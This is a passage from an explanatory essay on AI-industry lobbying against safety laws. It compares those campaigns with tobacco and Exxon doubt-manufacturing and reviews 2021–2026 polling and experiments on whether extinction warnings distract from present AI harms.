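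Some companies opposed AI laws even when those laws met the industry's stated objections. The industry complained about a patchwork of state laws, but American companies also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act, which gave 27 countries one set of rules. Another demand was to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Colorado's original law and the AI Act's high-risk category both regulated uses such as hiring, yet xAI sued over Colorado's law and companies asked for a delay to the EU's rules. The companies that raised these objections were often not the ones that fought these laws, so the pattern doesn't prove that any one company was insincere. Some opponents also softened their positions when the bills changed. Andreessen Horowitz approved of SB 53's allowances for start-ups, and by autumn 2026 OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most capable models.

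From 2025 on, opponents put more effort into attacking the advocates. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers had written 14 pages about SB 1047, much of it on particular clauses. By September 2026 the president was describing a conspiracy, and many of the posts in the Model Republic study called effective altruism a cult. This was a change of degree, since Marc Andreessen had already written about "Baptists and bootleggers" in 2023. The advocates had also come to spend tens of millions of dollars on elections, and a movement that does so should expect questions about its donors.

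### What the cigarette companies knew

Critics of the AI industry often compare it to the cigarette industry. According to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on December 14, 1953, to discuss the growing evidence against smoking. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, and to use it to spread doubt.

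Three weeks later, 14 companies and trade associations announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC) in a full-page advertisement. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million Americans, according to court papers excerpted with an archive copy of TIRC's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954). The signers wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, according to the text in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*. They promised to pay for research and to put people's health above every other consideration in their business.

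They also argued from past false alarms. Critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease over 300 years, they wrote, and "one by one these charges have been abandoned." That may have been true of many earlier charges, but it had no bearing on whether smoking caused lung cancer. The evidence for that was in studies of smokers, and the first solid ones had appeared in 1950, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. The advertisement instead opened by discussing experiments on mice.

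In early 1954 the signers could still point to scientists who disagreed, but they later lost that excuse. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, assessed the damage that a coming report by the US Surgeon General might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats his memo as evidence that top executives knew of the dangers by then.

Six years later someone at the same company, probably a marketing supervisor, proposed cigarette advertisements that would include text defending smoking. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, explaining that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* also quotes the project's objectives, which dismissed the industry's critics as "publicity-seeking opportunists" and described an attack on American free enterprise. The company developed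 the advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them with focus groups.

One company's marketing plan cannot show what the whole industry believed, but a court later examined far more evidence. In 2006 the federal judge Gladys Kessler found that tobacco companies had known many of the facts about smoking for at least 50 years, according to excerpts published by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group. She also found that they had "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents," as quoted in California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*.

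### Exxon's climate projections

Researchers have measured how much scientists at the oil company Exxon knew about global warming. For *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained a total of 16 projections of future temperature. Most came from models that Exxon's scientists had built or run, often with outside researchers.

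Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the warming that followed, both by date and relative to the heating effect of greenhouse gases, so that wrong assumptions about future emissions would not count against a good climate model. They judged 63 to 83 percent of the projections accurate. On average, the projections implied warming of 0.20°C per decade, plus or minus 0.04, about the same as projections by academic and government scientists. The company projections' average "skill score" was 67 to 75 percent, where 100 percent is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures stayed the same. The company's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would first be detectable in about 2000, give or take five years.

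Exxon's offense was to contradict its own scientists' results in public, where it exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models. It did not keep all of this science secret, since five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers. Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, because both have given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares, but other researchers can check their calculations against public documents.

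### A prediction from 2018

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, asked in 2018 whether companies would treat superintelligence the same way. He distinguished between skeptics who want to understand the question and people who voice doubt for other purposes, such as avoiding regulation. He took no position on whether the skeptics were right. At the time he found only hints of skepticism being used politically. Nobody was running an expensive advertising campaign, and personal attacks on worried researchers were rare.

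Baum thought this could change if AI became profitable enough for companies to fear regulation. He also thought the tactic could work better than it had for tobacco, because nobody can safely settle the question by building a superintelligence. Companies could also use the sincere doubts that many computer scientists already had, and some of the likely developers controlled search engines and social networks.

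He was right about the money and the attacks on critics. He also suggested that companies might voice concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their concern for nature. The pledge that AI executives made at the White House would fit that description, although Sacks accuses Anthropic of voicing concern to obtain regulation.

Some of Baum's other expectations have held up less well. He thought the people building AI might supply many persuasive skeptics, but many AI company employees signed the July 2026 letter on pacing. Opponents also had less need to cast doubt on superintelligence than he expected, because most of their arguments concerned start-ups, conflicting state laws and China. Someone who fully accepted the danger could still make those arguments. Companies also have not clearly used their platforms to suppress warnings. Jacob Coxon's thread reached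 its huge audience on X, which Elon Musk controls while also owning an AI company.

### How close is the likeness?

The AI and tobacco campaigns both used third parties. When Massachusetts proposed to make cigarette companies disclose their ingredients, Philip Morris used trade associations and other businesses to create the appearance of broad local opposition. *Hiding in the Shadows* reports that the company polled the public to learn which other industries would be the most useful allies. Build American AI's advertisements recruiting "grassroots" supporters served much the same purpose.

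Cigarette companies also promoted voluntary agreements, partly to head off binding rules. A 1989 planning document written for a large British-based tobacco company showed that the industry knew such agreements were ineffective, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025). The White House pledge could also help AI developers avoid binding rules, but nobody has produced a document in which the developers say they expect it to fail.

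Tactics are weak evidence, because groups with good causes also hire consultants, recruit allies and keep donors anonymous, as Public First does. The tobacco and oil cases are damning because the companies' own files contradicted what they told the public. Nobody has found comparable proof that an AI developer hid a scientific finding of catastrophic danger.

That absence is only mildly reassuring so far. Researchers published the first study of internal tobacco documents in 1995, 41 years after the "Frank Statement," and journalists uncovered Exxon's internal documents in 2015, 38 years after the earliest projection. ChatGPT is four years old, so if a developer had hidden an alarming test result, outsiders might well not know yet. That is a good argument for incident reports and whistleblower protection.

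A larger difference is that leading AI companies voice the warnings themselves. In the "Frank Statement", tobacco companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health, whereas the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI. Critics call this marketing. thezvi replies that the companies discourage their own staff from discussing the subject in public, mainly through cultural pressure, which would make little sense if they wanted to spread fear. This is a fair point, though a company might want to spread a frightening message and still control who delivers it. The pressure also means the public hears less from the people who know the systems best.

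The scientific evidence also differs. Doctors could measure the harm from smoking by comparing deaths among smokers and nonsmokers, but an AI catastrophe has not happened, so its harm can't be measured this way. A company that cites good-faith skeptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor is drawing on existing doubt rather than manufacturing it, but it would still mislead people if it left out their calls for more measurement.

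Oil is a better comparison than tobacco for judging what society could lose by restricting AI. Society would have lost little if people had smoked less in 1954, but it depended on oil for heat and transport, so an honest person could oppose a particular limit on oil. AI may turn out to be at least as useful as oil. A company can therefore have good reasons to fight a safety bill even if it is also protecting its profits.

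### Has the opposition persuaded the public?

The campaigns have not made Americans like AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) covers five recent surveys, each with more negative than positive answers. The Pew Research Center has asked people since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
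|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular and before most of the campaigns began. Concern then barely changed during three years of lobbying and advertising by both sides.

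The wording of a question has a large effect on survey results. Roser notes that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, which reduces the share of positive answers. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 42 percent chose good and 57 percent chose bad, but half of respondents said AI was good for them personally.

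Poll results on extinction vary just as much. In the October poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 73 percent for hacking and 65 percent for many lost jobs. But David Shor of Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that 64 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival." Both results can be right, because someone may think that AI could threaten humanity without rating the risk as high.

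The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults about ten days after Trump called the danger a hoax. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54 percent said too fast. Only 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI.

About 8 in 10 poll respondents called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This result is unfavorable to people who rely on the China argument, but respondents could support both goals without choosing between them. Shor's survey came closer to testing that choice. He reported that large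 majorities in both parties supported immediate government action even after hearing about the risk from China, though the strength of that result depends on how he described the risk.

Opponents can succeed without majority support if few people vote on the issue. Shor ranked AI 22nd in importance among 39 issues that autumn, about level with crime and up from 29th earlier in the year. He said its importance had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Neither party has a clear advantage, since 39 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither to handle AI well.

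### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Safety advocates also have critics who want more regulation and say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from biased software, disinformation and lost jobs. The journal *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Some of these critics add that AI companies benefit when people worry about future machines instead of current products.

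Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. They recruited 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons, for three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various harms, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely and how serious those harms were.

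The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. The main evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not replicate in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

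In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. That is a fair conclusion about people who read a few headlines, but the experiments could not show what years of such coverage might do.

A bigger problem for advocates may be that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. It predates Coxon's thread by ten months, and that thread brought extinction far more attention than any earlier warning. But attention on social media can fade quickly, and few people who read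 a thread will call a legislator.

Officials could also be distracted, since they have limited time and can pass only so many laws, but the experiments did not test this. The EU's code of practice may be an example, because it came to treat discrimination more lightly than loss of human oversight. However, lobbying by Google and Microsoft explains that change at least as well.
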